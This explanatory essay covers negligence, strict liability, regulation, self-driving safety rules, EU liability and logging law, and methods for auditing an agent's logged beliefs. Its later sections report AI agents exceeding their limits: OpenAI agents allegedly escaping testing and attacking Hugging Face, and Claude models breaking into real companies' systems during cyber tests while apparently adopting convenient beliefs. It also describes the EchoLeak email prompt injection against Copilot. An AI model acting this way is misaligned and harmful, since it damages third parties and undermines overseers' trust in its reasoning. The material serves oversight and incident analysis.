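At a loss of $40,000, even a rover that follows its sensor takes too little care, because avoiding tunnel A altogether would cost another $3,500 per trip and prevent $4,000 of expected harm. At a loss of $10,000, "always A" counts as reasonable although it hurts half of all residents. The formula sets no upper limit on risk, and neither does any other fixed penalty on harm. Courts have more freedom, since a jury usually decides, without calculating anything, what a reasonable person would have done.

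### What the operator should have known

The same reasoning applies to gathering information. The law treats people as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which is called constructive knowledge. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Hand considered two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

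An operator who switches off the rover's sensor therefore cannot use the resulting ignorance as a defence if taking the reading was worth its full burden. This mostly removes the incentive not to look. The incentive remains in a small range of losses, between $10,000 and $11,250, where skipping the reading is reasonable but entering tunnel A after a rocky reading is negligent. At a loss of $10,500, taking the reading costs $4,500, including the earnings it puts at risk, and prevents only $4,200 of expected harm. If the rover takes the reading anyway and it is rocky, entering tunnel A adds $8,000 in earnings but $8,400 in expected harm.

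The formula can also show when to retest a sensor. Suppose the resident's loss is $20,000 and there is a 10% chance that dust has reduced the sensor's accuracy to 60%. Following the worn sensor would cost $8,500 per trip in total, compared with $8,000 for tunnel B, so discovering the wear would save $500 per trip. For a fleet that will make 1,000 trips, a conclusive test is worth up to $50,000. If the test costs less than that, a court could treat an operator that skipped it as knowing what it would have shown.

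Negligence also requires that the lack of care caused the harm. Of every 50 rovers damaged with the sensor off, 40 would have received a rocky reading if it had been on, and 10 a clear one. Those 10 would have gone in and been damaged anyway, but nobody can tell which ones they were. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and each resident can show an 80% probability that the missing reading would have prevented the accident. All 50 could therefore win, although the operator's negligence caused only 40 of the losses.

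Wilful blindness is a narrower idea, under which courts treat a person who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as if they had known it. It matters for offences that require actual knowledge rather than just carelessness. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An operator who switches off the sensor when the probability of rocks is 50% may not meet the first condition. An operator has a much weaker defence if they get a rocky reading, believe that the probability is 80% and cancel a second reading to avoid confirming it.

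### Care and the amount of activity

If a resident's loss is $20,000, an operator takes the same care under negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, following the sensor costs $4,500 and avoids liability. Under strict liability, it costs $4,500 plus $2,000 in expected compensation, which is still less than the $10,000 cost of "always A". *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that the rules nevertheless differ in how much of a risky activity people choose to do.

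Suppose transporting a rover to a remote cave costs $6,500. A rover that follows its sensor earns $7,500 on average after the cost of the reading, so the operator expects to make $1,000. The expected harm to the resident is $2,000, which is more than the operator gains. A careful operator still sends the rover under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell gives the example of drivers who take every reasonable precaution but go out on a whim, because they won't have to pay for the accidents that careful driving fails to prevent.

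In the model, a person who does something z times, with care costing x each time, produces a total benefit of

b(z) − z × (x + p(x)h)

where b(z) is the benefit before these costs, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the person pays for care and harm, so they maximise the same quantity as society. Under negligence, they take the required care and then maximise b(z) − zx, which leaves out the remaining harm. Shavell finds that courts should partly make up for this by requiring more care than would otherwise be efficient, which also discourages the activity.

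A court also needs less information under strict liability. It has to observe only the harm, whereas under negligence it must work out the best level of care and compare that with what the defendant did. If the court can't observe a precaution, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, it can't make that precaution part of the negligence standard, but strict liability still gives the driver a reason to check.

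This advantage depends on whose behaviour needs to change. In Shavell's basic case, only the injurer affects the risk. If pedestrians can also reduce it by walking less, drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the full loss to choose the right amount of activity. A rule that only divides compensation between them cannot make both bear the full loss. Shavell concludes that strict liability, with an exception for careless victims, is better when reducing driving matters more than reducing walking, and that negligence is better in the opposite case.

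Under negligence, the price of a restaurant meal doesn't include the remaining risk of food poisoning, so customers who underestimate that risk eat out too often. Under strict liability, the restaurant pays for the harm and includes it in the price, so customers' mistakes about the risk no longer affect how often they eat out. But this works only for losses that money can compensate, so customers who underestimate the risk of death still eat out too often.

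American courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the second condition, under which a dangerous machine could become exempt as more people used it, even though total harm would grow.

### Paying afterwards or following rules in advance

A liability rule changes behaviour only if the injurer expects to pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds two reasons why this may fail, which are that the injurer may not have enough money and the victim may never sue. If y is the injurer's assets and q the probability of a suit after an accident, the injurer under strict liability minimises

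x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. In the cave, this gives the operator a reason to follow the sensor only if q × min(h, y) is above $11,250. With a loss of $20,000, an operator with assets of $10,000 would choose "always A" even if every victim sued. So would a rich one who expected half of the victims not to sue, perhaps because they could not trace the damage to its source. Negligence would still work here, provided that a careless operator pays for all the damage. Following the sensor would cost $4,500 and remove all liability, while "always A" would lead to expected payments of $5,000.

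Regulation can work even if the operator couldn't pay damages or would never be sued, but regulators usually know less than operators about individual risks. Suppose an accident would cause a loss of $5,000 in half of the caves and $60,000 in the other half, and only the operators know which is which. The cheapest policy overall is "always A" in the first group and "always B" in the second. A regulator who can set only one rule should require every rover to follow its sensor, because that is the best policy for the average loss of $32,500. The table shows how much more each approach costs per trip than the best policy for that cave.

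| Approach | $5,000 caves | $60,000 caves |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, operator can pay in full | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability, operator has $10,000 | $0 | $22,000 |
| Regulation | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The second row assumes that every victim sues. The operator then chooses "always A" in both groups, because it can lose at most $10,000 in the dangerous caves.

Shavell proves that liability alone works best if injurers can always pay and are always sued. If either condition fails badly enough, regulation works best and liability adds nothing. Between these two cases, using both is best. The regulator can then require less than it would without liability, because liability gives people who create larger risks a reason to do more than the minimum. Regulation can also help when the authority knows about a danger that the people creating it underestimate.

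The companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), also considers administrative costs. It suggests that existing practice broadly makes sense, with liability controlling most ordinary accidents and regulation playing a larger role in health and environmental hazards. A developer of autonomous agents could resemble either case. It often knows its systems better than any regulator, but a serious failure could cause more harm than the developer can pay for and spread that harm over people who never find out what caused their losses.

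### A formal rule of blame for driving

Engineers have tried to write the standard of care as mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is a set of rules intended as minimum requirements for every self-driving car, covering common situations such as following another car, changing lanes and driving where visibility is poor. Under RSS, a car that follows the rules is not to blame for a crash.

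The rule for following another car sets a minimum distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ (2bᵣ) − v_f² ÷ (2b_f)

The rear car travels at vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_f, and that the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at no less than bᵣ. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

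The minimum following distance is about 40 metres for two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the rear car gets closer than this, it must brake. If it fails to do so and hits the front car, it is to blame.

A pedestrian hidden behind a parked car is a problem of partial observability. A self-driving car can't assume that nobody is there, but it could hardly move if it had to allow for someone running out at any speed. RSS requires the car to drive slowly enough to respond to a hidden pedestrian who moves no faster than a reasonable limit. If the car does so and still hits a pedestrian who was moving faster than that, it is not to blame under RSS.

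In a simplified example, a pedestrian comes into view 3 metres to the side of the car's path, and pedestrians are assumed to move at no more than 2 metres per second. The car then has 1.5 seconds to stop. If it takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s², it can travel at no more than 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h. A child running at 4 metres per second would reach the car's path in 0.75 seconds, when the car could still be moving at 16 km/h. The car might hit the child without being to blame, because the child ran faster than the assumed top speed.

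This approach resembles shielding with belief supports. The car treats every hidden pedestrian moving within the speed limit as possible and doesn't estimate how likely one is. The approach is less strict than a shield that allows for every physically possible event, because the designers leave out unreasonable behaviour. Choosing what to leave out takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether someone was negligent, but the designers make it before any accident.

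Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that, by a mathematical theorem, following the rules guarantees collision avoidance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars travelling one behind the other do not collide under the model. But the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. If the front car in the earlier example braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop 5 metres sooner, and a car that had kept the minimum distance could hit it. The theorem also needs correct inputs, so a car that misjudges the distance ahead may break the rule while calculating that it complies.

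*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as promising zero accidents if all cars follow it, a condition that traffic with human drivers will not meet. It objects that the original proposal did not state the rules in formal logic, so nobody could work out all their consequences, and it sets out to supply such a logic. It also points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. A company can calculate the safe distance for a given braking rate, but not how fast a child may run before the car is no longer to blame. RSS also does not determine who pays for the child's treatment.

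### Software under the EU's new rules

In the European Union, a victim may be able to claim compensation without proving carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the previous directive continues to cover earlier ones. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules cover apps and AI systems, and that consumers can also claim for lost data.

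Member states must pass their own laws by 9 December 2026, when the rules start to apply, but as of 5 December not every country is ready. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

Under the directive, the victim must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, so liability is not purely strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. A rover that hits rocks after a misleading reading is therefore not automatically defective. The operator could not claim for the rover's broken wheels anyway, because the directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and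 to property used only for work.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was released or while it was still under the manufacturer's control. This defence is narrower than the one available under negligence because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether looking for it was worth the cost. The manufacturer of the rover that treats its readings as 95% reliable could not use this defence, because an ordinary software test would reveal the programming error.

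Dust on the sensor is a harder case. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after release. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software they still control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update could have helped the rover compensate for the dust, the manufacturer might still be liable.

Member states can also hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects. They can keep existing rules of this kind if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New rules must apply to specific product categories, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary.

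Proving a defect in complex software can be difficult, so the directive helps claimants who have a plausible case. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

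The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called for a new law, and one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has the AI Act.

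### California's suit against OpenAI

Harm during testing is central to a suit that California filed on 16 November 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

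Ignoring a warning and missing one are different accusations. A company that ignored a warning had the information and failed to act on it. A company that missed one may have known nothing, so its fault depends on whether better monitoring would have revealed the escape at a reasonable cost. The complaint makes the second accusation when it cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, as evidence of serious gaps in monitoring. Both accusations concern what the company knew or should have known about its agents, not what the agents believed.

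*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. If other laboratories have the same problem, OpenAI's precautions may have been normal for the industry, which is not a complete defence under *The T.J. Hooper*. A risk that every laboratory has identified is also harder to call unforeseeable.

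Although its argument resembles one for negligence, the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law. A court order could work like regulation by controlling future tests before they cause harm. A state can also sue over harm spread among many people who might not find it worthwhile to sue individually. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT is broader and includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

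The California case is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, accusing OpenAI of disregarding red flags. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and, according to Xinhua, that it publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. For foreseeability, the dates of the incidents matter more than their number. Only incidents before July could have warned OpenAI of the attack, even if the whole series looks predictable in hindsight.

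## What records of violations and beliefs can prove

A court needs records from before an accident to decide whether the operator should have foreseen it, but often the accident itself is the only evidence.

### Counting damaged wheels

Suppose an overseer finds a rover with broken wheels and wants to know which policy it was following. "Always A" causes damage in 50% of runs and "A only after a clear reading" in 10%, so the broken wheels favour "always A" by only 5 to 1. If the overseer initially thought the two policies equally likely, the probability of "always A" is now 83%. If only one operator in twenty uses "always A", that probability is 21%. Intact wheels are weaker evidence, favouring the careful policy by 1.8 to 1.

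More runs help distinguish policies with different damage rates. If 5 out of 10 rovers with the same software come back damaged, the evidence favours "always A" by about 165 to 1. But an overseer who sees only the wheels can't distinguish two policies with the same damage rate, however many runs there are. For example, a rover that ignores its sensor and enters tunnel A in a random fifth of runs is damaged 10% of the time, as often as a rover that follows its sensor. Yet in one run out of ten it enters after a rocky reading, which violates an interim limit of 5.

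Outcomes are more useful for checking an ex-ante chance constraint, because the overseer can count violations and estimate their probability. The difficulty is that serious violations should be rare. If each run has probability p of a violation, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that a policy with a higher violation rate would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for n above 30. After 100 clean runs, the bound is 3%. (The 3.6% given earlier for 100 sensor tests comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end.)

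An overseer therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to support the claim that a policy's violation rate is at most one in a thousand, or about 4,700 runs if one of them contains a violation. A policy that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. The chance is 22% for a policy twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. An operator who relies on outcomes alone needs either luck or a policy much safer than the limit requires.

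Other evidence can reduce the number of runs needed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for starting with an informative prior, a probability distribution that reflects what people already know. For example, an overseer who fully trusted 2,000 clean runs of a nearly identical older rover might ask for only 1,000 more. The paper also warns that cautious upper bounds can cause problems in later calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* finds that combining such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If 100 runs produce neither wheel damage nor a fall into a pit, the bound is 3% for each hazard. Adding the two gives 6%, but the same runs support a bound of 3% on the chance of either hazard. An informative prior can avoid this problem, though an operator who chooses the prior may assume the safety that the test should establish.

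### Changed conditions and hidden damage

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs will resemble them. If all 3,000 trips were to one cave where tunnel A happens to be clear, even "always A" would have a perfect record. The record may also be misleading after a software update, because the earlier runs used the old policy.

A small change in conditions can greatly weaken a bound obtained from testing. Suppose 5% of future caves will be icy but none of the tested caves were. The 3,000 clean runs then limit the violation rate to 0.1% only in ordinary caves. Every run in an icy cave could still end in a violation, so the overall rate could be as high as 5.1%.

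Some damage may also go unnoticed. If inspectors find only half of it, the upper bound doubles to 6 ÷ n, and the overseer needs 6,000 runs without a reported violation. If nobody knows what share the inspectors find, a clean record gives no useful bound. When a rover never returns from the cave, it either damaged its wheels or didn't, but the overseer can't give an ex-post verdict because nobody can inspect them.

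### What a log adds

A log of readings and actions can prove that the rover violated an interim limit, even when the outcome can't. If the log shows a rocky reading followed by entry into tunnel A, the rover took on an expected cost of 8 and violated an interim limit of 5, even if its wheels survived. Half of all runs under "always A" contain such a violation, so an overseer who reads five logs from such runs has a 97% chance of finding at least one.

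Entering tunnel A after a rocky reading does not prove a breach of the ex-ante standard, because the coin-tossing policy that keeps the average cost at 3 also does this after half of its rocky readings. To judge that policy by the ex-ante standard, an overseer must know what it does after every reading and how often each reading occurs.

Proving that a policy always meets the interim standard is harder. If a policy breaks the limit only after a rare sequence of readings, thousands of logs may not contain that sequence. The 3 ÷ n rule applies to breaches as well as to damage. An overseer who also has the software can feed it a rocky reading and see what it does instead of waiting for one.

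Logged beliefs can also make estimates of average harm more precise. Under "A only after a clear reading", the true cost is 10 in a tenth of runs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 9. The belief cost is 2 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 1. If the beliefs are correct, averaging the belief costs from 100 runs is as precise as averaging the true costs from 900 runs. If they are wrong, the estimate will be just as precise but centred on the wrong number.

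### Five checks on a logged decision

An overseer who wants to know whether a choice was justified can divide the question into five checks.

| Check | Records needed | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Are the observations complete? | Raw readings with times and sequence numbers, and when each sensor was on | The log omits a reading, or includes one that never reached the planner |
| Does the belief follow from them? | Starting belief, sensor model, software version and the belief at the time of the choice | The agent writes down the belief after choosing |
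| Is the model calibrated? | Stated probabilities and true states from many runs | Nobody learns the true state of the tunnels the rover avoided |
| Did the limit permit the action at that belief? | The limit, the remaining allowance, the available actions and the action carried out | Each step is within the limit but their total is not |
| Should the agent have gathered more evidence? | Available readings, what each would have cost, and the rule for when to stop | The agent looks again only after bad news |

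A mistake in the first check can invalidate the others. If the log leaves out earlier rocky readings and keeps only a later clear one, the overseer will mistake a breach for a permitted entry, just as a rover that forgot those readings would. Sequence numbers would reveal the gap if the rover cannot rewrite its own log.

The log should also distinguish what happened around the agent from what reached it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a software agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. The fault may lie in the scaffolding, the code that passes information between the AI model and its tools. A log of the terminal alone would make it look as if the agent had ignored the errors.

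For the second check, the overseer applies Bayes' rule to the logged readings, using the sensor's tested accuracy, and compares the result with the recorded belief. This would identify the rover with the programming error, whether or not it hit anything.

A recorded belief may also have had no effect on the choice. A planner could pick tunnel A for its reward and then record whatever belief would permit it. Saving the belief before the choice prevents the simplest version of this, but the planner may already have decided on an action by then. The overseer can test whether the belief affects the choice by replaying the same moment with a rocky reading. If the belief rises to 0.8 and the rover still enters the tunnel, its belief is not keeping it out of danger. This test is simple for a rover that stores its belief as a number, but a language model may have no such number to inspect.

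For the fourth check, the overseer needs the earlier risks, which determine the remaining allowance. The overseer also needs to know which other actions were available, since a planner with no permitted action may have taken the least dangerous one.

Whether the agent should have taken another reading depends on the cost of taking one. In the Tunnels problem that Ho and colleagues used, readings become more accurate as the agent gets closer to the rocks, but moving backwards has a cost. A log of only the readings the agent took would not show whether a better one was worth getting.

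Some faults are visible only across many logs. A rover that takes a second reading only when the first is rocky looks careful in any single run. Over 100 runs, the overseer would find a second reading after all 50 rocky first readings and none of the 50 clear ones.

### Testing calibration

The third check compares stated probabilities with what happened. Suppose a log contains 100 trips into tunnel A at a stated risk of 20%. If the rover is calibrated, about 20 trips should end in damage, and the number will fall between 12 and 28 in roughly 95% of such batches. With the worn sensor, the correct figure is 40%, so about 40 trips would end in damage and the overseer would notice. Smaller errors take more trips to detect. If the true risk were 25%, the overseer would need about 530 trips to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Very small stated risks are no easier to check than rare violations,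 and checking a claimed risk of one in a thousand again requires thousands of trips.

A correct average can also hide large errors. If clear readings lead to damage 40% of the time in dusty caves and never in clean ones, the damage rate across an equal mix of caves is 20%. The overseer should therefore compare results within each set of conditions, although this leaves fewer trips in each comparison.

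The operators also can't tell from the records how often the sensor's warnings are right, because the rover takes tunnel B after a rocky reading and nobody learns whether tunnel A was rocky. They could estimate this by inspecting a random sample of the avoided tunnels.

With the true states from such a sample, the overseer can also detect beliefs that are calibrated but uninformative. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the true state, counted as 1 for rocks and 0 for no rocks, so lower scores are better. A rover that always states a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that correctly uses a sensor with 80% accuracy scores 0.16. The rover that treats its worn sensor as 95% accurate scores about 0.36, which is worse than it would score without a sensor.

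### Judging a decision after the outcome

People who review a decision usually know how it turned out, which can distort their judgement even when the records are complete. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome, and each of the other groups read that a different one of the four had occurred. The group that did not learn the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while the group that read that the British had won gave it 57%. The effect persisted in a second experiment when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result. Chen and colleagues repeated that experiment with 890 people in 2021 and also found hindsight bias.

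Outcomes can affect how people judge a decision even when the probabilities are not in dispute. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in 2023 and found a larger effect, which appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

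In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), the study closest to an overseer's work, Kamin and Rachlinski had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. Ice and debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, at a cost of $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. They told the students that the precaution was justified if the annual probability of a preventable flood was above 10%.

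| What participants heard | Participants | Favoured the precaution or found the city liable |
|---|---|---|
| A planning hearing before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| A trial after a flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| The same trial, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

The evidence was almost identical in all three versions. In the third, the judge also told participants to think of ways events could have turned out differently, but this made no detectable difference. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that participants may have ignored the instruction, since the studies where similar methods worked required people to state the alternatives themselves.

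The experiment is limited because its participants were students who decided alone, and those in the trials received no instructions about the burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Many participants gave a probability of 5% or 15%, on either side of the 10% threshold, so some may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number to fit it. An overseer's written probability can therefore be chosen to fit a decision already made, as can a belief that an agent records after its choice. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi found in 1998 that judges were less susceptible to hindsight bias than jurors.

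It is reasonable to give the outcome some weight when judging a decision. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be evidence both of how likely it was and of how well someone decided, and that courts treat such evidence inconsistently. Without a log, the overseer was right to become more suspicious of "always A" after finding broken wheels. With a complete log that shows a clear reading, the same damage is weak evidence about whether entering was justified, though it may be a reason to retest the sensor. In the drawbridge case, a flood in the first winter is some evidence that floods are common, but the question was what the city should have concluded without that evidence.

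Operators can reduce the bias by ending each log at the moment of choice and hiding the result from reviewers. They also need to include logs from undamaged rovers, since reviewers who see only accident files will know how each run ended. Hiding the result would be harder in court. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that the jury judges the precautions before it hears the outcome, but a jury would probably guess that an accident had happened.

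### What EU law requires people to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain sensitive uses and some safety components of products, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

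For all other high-risk systems, the article does not specifically require a record of the system's probabilities or the options it rejected. An overseer could therefore have a compliant log and still be unable to check whether a belief followed from the observations.

Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's text of *Article 19*. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change this period. Six months may be too short if a fault stays hidden for years.

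None of these logging duties applies yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery out of the main rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028, so an autonomous rover sold as a machine would probably get its logging duties from that regulation.

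The duty to report serious incidents under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act formally took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, and the amending regulation postponed the rules that define them, so it is unclear whether anyone has to report yet. After an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* also restricts changes to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which protects the overseer's ability to replay the decision with the software that made it.

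The AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, gained the power to order operators to keep any data it needs to assess compliance. An order that arrives after an accident cannot recover records already deleted. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that providers should document relevant information continuously because early signs of an incident are easily lost or overwritten.

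Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's reporting commitments. After a serious incident, signatories must report the chain of events and the model's involvement, and provide a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and the last within 60 days of resolving the incident.

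### Records for incidents involving AI agents

Ezell and colleagues describe what investigators would need for such an analysis when the agent runs on a language model and uses tools such as a browser. They divide causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a misleading web page) and cognitive errors. A cognitive error can occur when the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term "cognitive error" describes visible flaws in behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

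They recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive details for investigators who ask.

| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Full inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, settings such as the random seed, and links to public documentation | Training and test details, and a log of changes; access to the same version in serious cases |
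| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The tool's state matters because a complete activity log can still omit something relevant. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which would not show that someone had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

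Ezell and colleagues use a vulnerability called EchoLeak to show what public information leaves out. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The assistant may have failed to distinguish the instructions from a trusted request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The leak alone doesn't show whether the assistant held a wrong belief or took an action that its correct belief should have ruled out. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning.

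Keeping all of this is expensive and exposes private information. The paper proposes that companies store full logs for a limited period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation or the agent does risky work, such as making financial decisions. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

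Even with longer storage, a log may preserve a belief that the agent never acted on. A model's written reasoning is the most direct record of what the agent believed, because it can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

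## Reconstructing what an AI agent believed after the 2026 Claude incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic had to decide how far to trust the written reasoning of its models. Several versions of Claude, its family of language models, had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test prompts told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Much of their reasoning described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. If the models had good reason to believe this, they made a justified mistake, like a rover that hits rocks after its sensor showed a clear path. There was no recorded probability, so investigators had to infer what the models believed from their written reasoning, their answers to questions and their behaviour when the evidence changed.

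Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find hidden information by breaking into a practice target. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model could not reach its practice target, searched the internet for alternatives, and broke into another company's application.

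### From a reasonable mistake to biased reasoning

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend).

The argument has some force, because the prompt's statement about the internet was itself evidence. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the statement being wrong. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would raise that probability to 91%. But if a good simulation would produce nearly the same observations, the probability would hardly change. Anthropic pointed out that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

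Some details already counted against this reading in July. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic also acknowledged that a human participant who went to the same lengths to publish the package would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

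Critics soon objected that Anthropic had taken the models' reasoning at face value. They argued that a model may adopt whatever belief lets it finish its task. They asked whether the company had examined the models' internal activity, or had inserted a thought such as "this looks like the real world" to see whether the attack stopped.

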